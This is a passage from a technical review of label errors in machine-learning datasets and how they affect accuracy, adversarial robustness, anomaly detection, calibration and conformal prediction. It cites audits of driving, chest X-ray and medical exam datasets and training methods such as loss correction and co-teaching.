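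Rail data has similar faults. Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, ran nine automatic checks on a German railway dataset that people had already inspected, and found errors in 2.18% of 1.65 million annotation elements. The checks use only the annotation files, not the images, so they can catch a "person" more than 3 metres tall but not a person beside the track whom nobody labelled.

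None of these teams measured whether a vehicle trained on faulty boxes drives less safely than one trained on corrected boxes. Justo Miro and colleagues leave that to future work, since it would require correcting whole datasets and retraining models. The audits do undermine any claim that a detector finds a certain share of pedestrians, if the developer measured that share against labels like KITTI's. A claim based on crash records would not depend on the boxes.

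### Chest X-ray labels taken from written reports

Having radiologists label hundreds of thousands of X-rays would be very expensive, but hospitals already have a written report for each one. The makers of the largest public datasets therefore used programs that search the reports for disease names. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) explains that the program behind CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays, marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank.

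Such programs can misread a report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a patient with lymphoma and a fever, whose doctor had requested an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist wrote that nothing in the image suggested pneumonia, but the program found the word and labelled the image "pneumonia".

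A program can read a radiology report perfectly and still produce a label that doesn't fit the image, because radiologists write for other doctors and may leave out a known condition, writing only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compares labels from reports with labels from images for 1,000 studies. In 239 cases the report label was "normal" but the image reader had found something, and in 194 the report label was "abnormal" but the image reader had found nothing. Some of these disagreements were matters of judgement, such as whether to mention a slightly enlarged heart.

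#### A radiologist re-reads ChestX-ray14

ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, with labels that a program extracted from radiology reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label and judged whether the finding was visible. He applied a lenient rule, which accepted any plausible sign of the finding, and a stricter one closer to clinical practice. The table compares his results with the accuracy the dataset's makers published.

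| Label | Makers' figure | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | none | 14% | 10% |

The makers had compared their program's output with the text of reports from another collection. Its score of 100% for enlarged hearts meant that it read reports well, but users could easily take the score to mean that the images showed enlarged hearts.

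The "emphysema" label did so badly because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images with that label, the patient had air trapped under the skin rather than the lung disease.

The label for a collapsed lung may be the most dangerous one in the table, even though it was correct 90% of the time. A chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, was visible in 80% of the images, and often there was no other sign of a collapsed lung. In images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. A model could score well by recognising drains and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

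Oakden-Rayner trained no model, so he was warning of a failure he hadn't observed. He also read the images alone and at reduced quality. He checked just 50 per label, so the 76% he found correct for "normal" is compatible with a true figure of roughly 63% to 86%. He checked only whether the assigned labels were right, so his figures don't show how often the program missed a disease. Still, an accuracy score measured against these labels can't support a claim that a model finds disease in X-rays.

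Newer test sets rely more on experts. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three chest radiologists independently reviewed every study. But they judged labels that a language model had already extracted from the report, and people tend to accept suggestions. Penquitt and colleagues found that their own annotators chose a class about 17 percentage points more often when it was suggested for kitchen objects, but no more often for objects in KITTI. These figures don't show how large the effect is for X-rays.

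### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

An accurate label can still be a bad choice of training target. The best-known case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

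Cost and need are related, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

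The mistake was to use cost as a stand-in for need, so more careful annotators would not have helped, and a label audit that checked the cost figures against the bills would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers could detect this mistake only because they also had records of the patients' illnesses.

This case comes closest to documented harm because hospitals were using the algorithm and it directed help away from people who needed it. The study measured who qualified for help but not how many patients became sicker as a result. Even if the algorithm predicted costs accurately, the claim that it found the sickest patients was false.

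### An audit of medical exam questions

Developers often cite exam scores as evidence that a language model knows medicine. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) audited part of the answer key for four medical benchmarks with 3,076 questions in total. Their auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each question and then judged the key without seeing the answers of the models under test. A second automated reviewer was instructed to defend the key, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key's answer.

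The audit covered 612 questions. The four leading models had disagreed on 445, and all twelve models in the main comparison had missed another 107. The remaining 60 were a random sample of questions that all twelve had answered correctly. Of the 125 flags that stood, only 22 were for plainly wrong answers, while 3 were for outdated answers, 37 for questions with an equally good alternative, and 63 for ambiguous or flawed questions. One question asked whether a particular index alone is an adequate measure of how stroke patients recover. All twelve models answered "no", but the answer key was "yes".

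The flagged share, 20%, is not the benchmarks' overall noise rate, because most of the audited questions were hard for models. None of the 60 easy questions was flagged, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of almost 5% among easy questions. More than 1,000 questions of medium difficulty were not audited.

Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and didn't change their ranking, except to break a tie between two versions of DeepSeek V4. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all twelve models had missed 65 of the removed questions. Dropping a question that every model missed raises every score and can't change the ranking, whether or not the answer key was wrong. Dropping only those 65 questions would have raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 86.8% to 88.7%, compared with 89.9% after all 125 were removed.

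The auditor may also share the models' mistakes, since models often choose the same wrong answer. When a flag remained on a question that most models had answered the same way, the reviewer usually gave that answer too. No clinician had yet judged the flagged questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal released them for clinicians to review.

In the same study, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and asked for the answer in words, a much larger effect than two or three points. Patients' questions don't come with answer options, so when a developer cites an exam score to show that a model gives safe medical advice, the exam's format weakens that claim more than errors in its answer key do.

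## How models learn from wrong training labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose a training set has 1,000 similar photographs of cats, and annotators labelled 800 of them "cat" and the rest as various other animals. If the model can't tell the photographs apart, its average loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 80%. Its top answer is then "cat" for all 1,000 photographs, including the 200 with wrong labels.

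A model can learn to label items correctly despite wrong labels in its training data only if the correct label is the most common one among similar items and the model learns what those items have in common instead of memorising each label.

### How much uniform noise a model can tolerate

With K classes and uniform noise at rate r, a share 1 − r of the items in each class have the correct label. Each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears on a share r/(K − 1). The correct label is therefore the most common one if

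1 − r > r/(K − 1)

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in r gives

r < (K − 1)/K

If errors are spread evenly across ten classes, the correct label remains the most common one in each class until 90% of the labels are wrong. When 80% are wrong, 20% of the items in a class still have the correct label, while each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 9%. With two classes, such as a choice between two replies, the limit is 50%.

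*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that below this limit certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grow, without any special treatment of the noise. This guarantee does not extend to small datasets, where a wrong label could easily outnumber the correct one by chance. At 80% noise, 1,000 similar photographs would have about 200 correct labels and 89 of each wrong one, but ten photographs would have only about two correct labels and one of each wrong one.

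In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST's handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. About one in ten random labels is right by chance, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct. That is a noise rate of 89%, close to the 90% expected if every label were random. Their best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every correct one, the best network reached 85% accuracy.

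The result required a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty. The researchers also kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding wrong ones. In an ordinary dataset, each mistake replaces a correct label, and they found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining wrong ones.

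They also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. But the errors never depended on the individual image, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that cluster in unusual cases.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs of road users, half of them pedestrians and half cyclists. Of these, 1,000 show wheelchair users, who should be labelled "pedestrian". Annotators label 600 of the wheelchair users "cyclist" and make no other mistakes.

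The overall noise rate is only 0.6%, but 60% of the labels for wheelchair users are wrong. A model that recognises wheelchair users as a distinct group and predicts their most common label will call all 1,000 of them cyclists. It will be wrong on 1% of the photographs, so it will be less accurate than its labels. Learning from the most common label corrected the scattered mistakes in the cat photographs, but here it extends the annotators' mistake to the 400 wheelchair users they labelled correctly.

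Collecting more data from the same annotators would not help. Ten times as many photographs would include 6,000 wheelchair users labelled "cyclist" and 4,000 labelled "pedestrian". On a test set with the same errors, the faulty model would score 99.6%, while a model that made no mistakes would score only 99.4%.

The damage depends on how finely the model distinguishes between people. If it treats wheelchair users like any other pedestrians, the 49,000 correct labels for other pedestrians will push it towards the right answer. A more capable model may be more likely to learn the annotators' mistake, which fits Northcutt and colleagues' suggestion that large models learn systematic errors that small ones can't.

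Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) showed the effect of concentrated errors in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They changed 60% of the labels for five of MNIST's ten digits, each to its own fixed wrong digit, so that most 2s were labeled 7. Only about 30% of all the labels were wrong, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 53.0%, roughly what we'd expect if the network got the five untouched digits right and the other five wrong. Rolnick and colleagues' network did far better with 89% of its labels wrong, although it also had much more data.

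*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that when labeling errors depend on the item, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the noise level. In the road example, a model can't learn from the labels alone that the 600 wheelchair users aren't cyclists. It needs another source of information, such as a set of carefully checked labels.

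### Memorisation and early learning

In practice, networks often tolerate much less uniform noise than the formula allows, because they can memorise wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. An image network called Inception still learned all the training labels, but scored 9.8% on the test images, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

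When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. These experiments raised the question of why networks flexible enough to fit random labels do so well on real ones, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses it.

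In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked networks during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Correct labels follow shared patterns, so learning one pattern fits many examples, whereas each random label has to be learned separately.

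A developer can use this by stopping training near the peak, but finding the peak requires held-out labels that don't repeat the errors in the training set. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Preventing memorisation can also harm performance on rare cases. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes the argument that many datasets contain examples with features that appear only once, and that a network must memorise these examples to predict them correctly. Stopping training early may keep the network from memorising these examples as well as the wrong labels.

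Clustered errors cause the opposite problem, because a network can learn them as a pattern. On measuring memorisation, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) notes that when noise depends on the item, a model that agrees with wrong labels may have learned regularities in the errors. In the road example, a network could learn the simple rule "people on wheels are cyclists" early, so stopping training early might not prevent the mistake.

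### Human errors in CIFAR-N

Most of these experiments used simulated errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CIFAR-N, which uses human errors instead. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and treated the original labels as correct. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. The researchers also made a harder set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one. People made all the errors in this set, but its 40% error rate is higher than any ordinary annotator's.

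The errors depended on the image as well as its class. Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each class into five groups of similar pictures and found that the patterns of mistakes differed between groups by more than chance could explain. In CIFAR-100, the most common human label for each of the pine tree, shrew and streetcar classes was wrong. Some of the other errors are debatable, such as the label "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish.

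To see whether the pattern mattered, the researchers simulated errors that confused the same classes at the same rates, regardless of the image. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training did worse with the human errors, by 4 percentage points at 9% noise and 9 points at 40%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images, whose wrong labels the networks memorised more easily. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only about 1 point, and a few methods did slightly better with the human errors. Simulated noise therefore often makes training look more robust than it is, though by varying amounts.

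The results also show that models aren't always more accurate than the labels they were trained on. With 40% noise, the ordinary network was 78% accurate, while its labels were about 60% accurate. With 9% noise, the network was only 88% accurate, below the labels' 91%.

### Correcting the loss with a table of confusion rates

If a developer knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, training can allow for it. Patrini and colleagues do this with the table T(i, j) that describes class-dependent noise. Suppose that annotators label 30% of dogs "cat" but never mislabel a cat:

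| True class | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 70% | 30% |
| Cat | 0% | 100% |

The correction, which Patrini and colleagues call "forward", works as follows:

1. The model looks at a photograph and estimates the probability of each true class, for example 90% dog and 10% cat.
2. The table converts these into the probabilities of each label. The probability of the label "dog" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 37%.
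3. The loss compares the actual label with these converted probabilities. If the label is "cat", the usual loss is −ln(0.37), or about 1.0. Without the correction, it would be −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.
4. Training adjusts the model to lower the corrected loss. In use, the developer drops the conversion and reads the model's estimate of the true class.

The correction can work even when most of a class's labels are wrong. If annotators labelled 60% of dogs "cat", the correction would convert a model's 100% probability that a photograph showed a dog into a 60% probability of the label "cat", which matches the data. In the MNIST experiment where 60% of the images of five digits had wrong labels, the correction raised accuracy from 53.0% to 97.3% when the researchers supplied the true table.

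Developers rarely know the true table, so Patrini and colleagues also estimated it from the noisy data. They trained an ordinary network and then, for each class, found an image that the network assigned to it with very high probability. They assumed this image really belonged to the class and used the network's probabilities for it as that class's row in the table. This method requires every class to have some unmistakable examples, and the network to predict the noisy labels accurately.

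The estimates were often poor. With an estimated table, accuracy in the same MNIST experiment was 64.9%. On CIFAR-100, again with 60% of labels changed, accuracy was 68.4% with the true table but 15.9% with an estimated one, slightly worse than with no correction. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, found a more extreme failure on MNIST. With 45% of each digit's labels changed to the next digit, correction with an estimated table gave 0.24% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, so the network must have made systematic mistakes.

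Even a correct table can't fix errors that depend on the item. In the road example, annotators mislabelled 600 of 50,000 pedestrians, so the table would give every pedestrian a 1.2% chance of being labelled "cyclist", but the real chance for wheelchair users is 60%. The corrected model would still give wheelchair users about a 59.5% probability of being cyclists.

Results on real data were similarly modest. On Clothing1M, where about 38% of labels are wrong, Patrini and colleagues built their table from images that had both noisy and checked labels. The correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on just 50,000 checked labels helped more, giving 75.2%. The noisy labels were still useful, since training first on the million noisy labels with the correction and then on the checked ones gave 80.4%.

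### Choosing probable clean items with two networks

Co-teaching, the method that Han and colleagues introduced, needs no table of confusion rates. It relies on early learning: if a network learns correct labels before wrong ones, an example that still has a high loss early in training probably has a wrong label. With a noise rate of 20%, training proceeds like this:

1. The developer starts two networks with the same design but different random settings.
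2. Both networks process the same small batch of examples, and each ranks the examples by their loss.
3. Each network selects the examples with the lowest losses. At first it keeps nearly all of them, but over ten passes through the data the share falls to 80%, so that it discards as many examples as are thought to have wrong labels.
4. Each network passes its selection to the other, which trains on it.

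The two networks exchange selections because a network that trained only on its own selection would reinforce its mistakes. Networks with different starting points should make somewhat different mistakes.

When Han and colleagues randomly gave wrong labels to half of CIFAR-10's images, ordinary training ended at 48.9% accuracy and co-teaching at 74.0%. When they instead changed 45% of each class's labels to one particular wrong class, the accuracies were 49.5% and 72.6%. With this second kind of noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, co-teaching ended at 34.8%, only about 3 points above ordinary training.

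Co-teaching assumes that the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong. On MNIST with 45% noise, it reached 87.6% accuracy when it discarded 45% of the examples, but 66.7% when it discarded 22.5%. Accuracy rose to 97.9% when it discarded about 56%, then fell to 69.5% when it discarded 67.5%.

Wei and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 images with human labeling errors, including co-teaching+ (a later version of co-teaching) and DivideMix. DivideMix also separates examples by loss, but it keeps the suspect images and ignores their labels.

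| Training method | Original labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Loss correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% |

DivideMix lost less than 3 points of accuracy even with 40% of the labels wrong. Some of its lead comes from other training techniques, since it also did best on the original labels. The table reports average accuracy, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the results don't show how accurate the methods are on rare cases.

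#### When a high loss means a rare case

A correctly labelled example can have a high loss because it is unusual. Co-teaching may then discard it, which is a serious problem if the unusual cases are the dangerous ones.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, observed this with photographs of skin lesions. The most common diagnosis had about 54 times as many images as the rarest. They changed 40% of the labels to similar-looking diagnoses and trained small classifiers on top of a large pre-trained image model. Co-teaching was 68% accurate overall but missed every case of three rare conditions. One was squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that classifiers trained the ordinary way detected 53% of the time.

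Examples of the rare conditions had high losses because they were rare and so many of their labels were wrong, so co-teaching removed them from training. On a more balanced set of blood-cell images, co-teaching averaged 94% accuracy across the classes, compared with 82% for ordinary training. The noise was simulated in both cases, but the comparison suggests that class imbalance caused the failure.

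Li and Wang conclude that low loss is not a reliable sign of a correct label in this setting, because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since low loss still identified mostly correct labels. With 40% uniform noise, 95% of the labels were correct in the roughly two fifths of the data with the lowest losses. The share was 82% when the errors were between similar diagnoses. However, selecting examples by low loss did not protect the rare conditions.

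Other methods can also favour larger groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested training methods designed to withstand label noise, using data in which one group made up 30% of the examples. It measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The larger group's calibration held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the smaller group's was sensitive to errors even at low rates.

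### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Many methods still rely on early learning. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the idea that low-loss examples are probably labeled correctly a cornerstone of the field. The main practical change is that developers now often start from a pre-trained model, which has learned useful features before it sees any noisy labels.

*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trained networks on images without labels. This improved accuracy at every noise level tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it also helped with the human errors in CIFAR-N. In *Label Noise* (2024), Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues had already obtained the best results at the time on CIFAR-N by training a linear classifier on features learned without labels and ignoring the noise. A linear classifier has much less capacity to memorise individual labels than a full network.

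Adjusting pre-trained features during training on noisy labels sometimes works better than keeping them fixed. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) tested models that map what is visible in satellite and aerial images. On one dataset, every model scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower with fixed features than with adjustable ones. The type of error also mattered. Randomly shifted labels did the least damage on all nine datasets, and incomplete labels did more on the two that the researchers studied most closely.

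Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested concentrated errors directly in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They used a dataset of bird images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and put wrong labels only on the exceptions, such as waterbirds over land. An existing method that corrects labels using those of similar images got 88.1% of the worst-performing group right when 10% of the exceptions had wrong labels, but only 7.5% when 60% did. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the method had mostly learned the wrong answer for that group, as we would expect from the wheelchair example.

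Jo and colleagues' own method still got 78.3% right at 60% noise. It gives more weight to training images that resemble a small set of images with checked labels and known groups. This set supplies information that the noisy labels lack, but someone has to identify the groups that matter and find examples of them. Jo and colleagues say that handling groups entirely missing from the checked set remains an open problem. If a developer didn't think to include wheelchair users, for example, the method would not give them this protection.

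## What noisy training does to adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and statistical guarantees

A model trained on many wrong labels can still score well on clean test images, but safety claims often depend on more than average accuracy. A developer may also claim that tiny changes to an input cannot make the model err, that the model detects inputs unlike its training data, or that its confidence scores are reliable. Label noise can damage each of these properties while barely changing accuracy.

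### How a memorised label helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model answer wrongly. A model's adversarial error is the share of inputs for which such an alteration exists within a given size limit.

If a network memorises a picture of a 0 that is mislabelled as a 1, it will usually also classify almost identical pictures as 1s. Ordinary test images rarely fall inside this small region of errors, so accuracy stays high, but an attacker can alter a nearby image so that it falls inside.

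Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, all of the same true class. The model has memorised 20 well-spaced wrong labels, and each creates a region of wrong answers 0.01 wide. Together the regions cover 0.2% of the line, so the model is 99.8% accurate. But an attacker who can move a point by up to 1 in either direction can reach each region from a stretch 2.01 wide. The 20 stretches cover 40.2% of the line, so the adversarial error is about 200 times the ordinary error.

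Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found this pattern in real networks. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, added random pixel noise to make 4,000 training images, and flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and ordinary test error and adversarial error both stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network fitted every label. Its test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates, but its adversarial error jumped. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose much faster than ordinary error.

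The researchers also found that, in the network's internal representation, the altered 0s it mistook for 1s lay close to the training 0s mislabeled as 1s. The network had far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when it had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. Stopping training early therefore helps robustness as well as accuracy.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered inputs. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and found that an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network disagreed with 997 training labels, and 994 of those were among the randomised ones. They take this as evidence that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. But if they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted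 almost nine tenths of them.

Adversarial training also lowers test accuracy, because it ignores some rare images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 81.6% at the strongest setting of the defence. The researchers also found that networks trained on clean labels can still be vulnerable, so cleaning the labels isn't enough.

### A theorem and its assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* that wrong labels guarantee adversarial error if there is enough training data. They assume two classes, uniform label noise at rate η, and a classifier that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. The theorem places no other condition on the type of model or its training.

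Let ρ be the largest change the attacker can make. Choose a bounded region that contains a share μ of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (8N / μη) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error is at least μ/4.

The proof uses balls of radius ρ/2. With enough data, each of the more crowded balls will probably contain a mislabelled point. Any two points in a ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in that ball onto the mislabelled point.

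For example, suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Ten balls, each an interval 0.1 wide, cover the range. With 1% of labels wrong and δ at 5%, about 48,000 examples are enough to guarantee an adversarial error of at least 25%.

The guarantee has little direct use for images, because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, would need about 10^784 examples, although networks become vulnerable with 50,000. They also proved that the guarantee can't be improved much without further assumptions, because for some data a classifier can fit a huge number of noisy labels and remain robust. They suspect that real networks are less robust than the theorem requires because they spread each memorised mistake over a larger region than necessary.

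The theorem assumes that the model fits every label, but a model trained for a single pass over its data typically still disagrees with many of the wrong labels at the end. Such a model isn't necessarily robust, because it may have memorised some wrong labels, particularly ones repeated in the data, and those could still create regions of wrong answers. Later training for many passes on a small dataset brings the model closer to meeting the assumption.

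#### Human errors do less damage here

Human errors harmed adversarial robustness less than uniform noise did, although they had been worse for accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit all the labels in CIFAR-N, the relabelled version of CIFAR. With 9% human errors on CIFAR-10, the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while the same rate of uniform noise did clearly more harm.

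They attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel unusual images. These have few close neighbours, so each memorised mistake endangers few other images. That is reassuring about average robustness, but the images still in danger would be the unusual ones, so a claim about rare cases would need a separate test.

Uniform noise, by contrast, is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal proved that it causes at least half as much adversarial error as a saboteur who chooses which training inputs to mislabel, if the training set is somewhat larger and the attacker can change test inputs by twice as much.

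### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give one of its ten answers even for a photograph of food. Developers can add an anomaly detector, which gives each input a familiarity score, and send the least familiar inputs to a person. The simplest detector uses the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer, on the assumption that this probability is lower for kinds of things that were not in the training data.

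In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 such detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. They used six sets of real labels with noise rates from 9% to 40%, including CIFAR-N and part of Clothing1M. For each set, they made two artificial versions with the same noise rate, one with uniform noise and one with class-dependent noise. Adding four clean sets brought the total to 22. They trained three network designs three times on each set and saved each network when it performed best on clean validation images and again at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers. The unfamiliar images came from seven other collections, including house numbers, textures, satellite pictures and food.

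Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. With only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 points. The next table gives the best result for each of four detectors on CIFAR-10 with human labeling errors.

| Detector | Correct labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
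|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (probability of the top answer) | 91.3% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| KLM (compares the probabilities with each class's average) | 90.8% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 74.8% |
| KNN (distance to the nearest known images) | 93.6% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| GRAM (patterns in several layers of the network) | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |

Detectors that compare an image's internal features with those of known images performed best under label noise. GRAM did best overall, but only with one network design. With the other two, it was often worse than guessing.

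#### Mistakes that look like anomalies

Much of the drop has a simple cause. Most detectors can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the classifier gets wrong. On that comparison MSP's median AUROC was about 50%, and only four detectors reached 60%. Label noise makes the classifier misclassify more images, so this weakness counts for more:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC on correctly classified images + error rate × AUROC on misclassified images

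Suppose a detector scores 95% on images the classifier gets right and 50% on those it gets wrong. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the detector's overall score is about 93%. If label noise cuts the classifier's accuracy to 80%, the overall score falls to 86%, even though the detector is no worse on either group.

Some of these false alarms are useful, because a person who checks a misclassified image may correct the answer. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether a detector should treat such images as normal. But if a developer can have people check only a fixed number of inputs, these false alarms will cause them to miss more of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC doesn't show how many, because it averages over every possible cut-off for raising an alarm. A safety claim needs the miss rate at the cut-off the developer will use.

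The type of noise mattered even when accuracy was similar. Most detectors handled human errors better than artificial ones at the same rate, and uniform noise was the hardest. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that scattered errors lower a classifier's confidence everywhere, whereas clustered errors leave it high outside the clusters.

Starting from a pre-trained network didn't remove the problem. In a harder test, the researchers trained pre-trained networks further on some species of bird or models of aircraft and tested whether the detectors could spot the others. All 20 detectors got worse as uniform noise increased, and their scores moved towards 50%.

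### When confidence no longer matches accuracy

Label noise can also worsen a model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Scattered wrong labels tend to make a model underconfident. In the earlier cat example, the model gave "cat" a probability of only 80%, even though "cat" was always right.

Clustered errors can instead make a model overconfident. The model that learned to call wheelchair users cyclists would be 60% confident in that label and wrong every time. If a system refers doubtful cases to people, underconfidence mostly costs money, but overconfidence about one group can let errors about that group through without review.

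Experiments with artificial noise mostly show underconfidence. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that simple classifiers of MNIST digits became less certain and less accurate as the share of random labels rose from 0% to 5%. According to *ProSelfLC* (2022), networks trained on noisy labels have much lower confidence than accuracy until they start to fit the wrong labels.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) studied Laya, a small language model that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as which department should handle a complaint. Khan and Misri trained it on 2,818 examples labelled by a larger model, then corrupted some of the labels and trained it again. Laya was overconfident when trained on the original labels, but in every run with added noise, its average confidence fell below its accuracy.

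| Added noise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, uniform | −0.2 points |
| 20%, uniform | −3.4 points |
| 40%, uniform | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each answer replaced by one that is easily confused with it | −7.4 points |

At 10% noise the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but its accuracy changed too little to distinguish from chance, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the shift. Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting only once, on artificial text. Laya's training procedure also adjusts its confidence using held-back training data, which contained wrong labels too, so the experiment can't show whether the shift came from the training or the adjustment.

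A poorly calibrated model can also get a good calibration score. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which overconfident and underconfident predictions in one group cancel out, leaving an error of just 0.003. The same cancellation could produce a low error for a model that is underconfident about most road users and overconfident about wheelchair users.

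### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the model's confidence being accurate. Instead of one answer, it outputs a set of answers that contains the true one at a promised rate, called the coverage. It needs a calibration set, meaning labelled examples that the developer did not use for training. For a promise of 80% and nine calibration photographs, it works like this:

1. For each photograph, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the photograph's label. A high score means that the label surprised the model. Suppose the scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.92.
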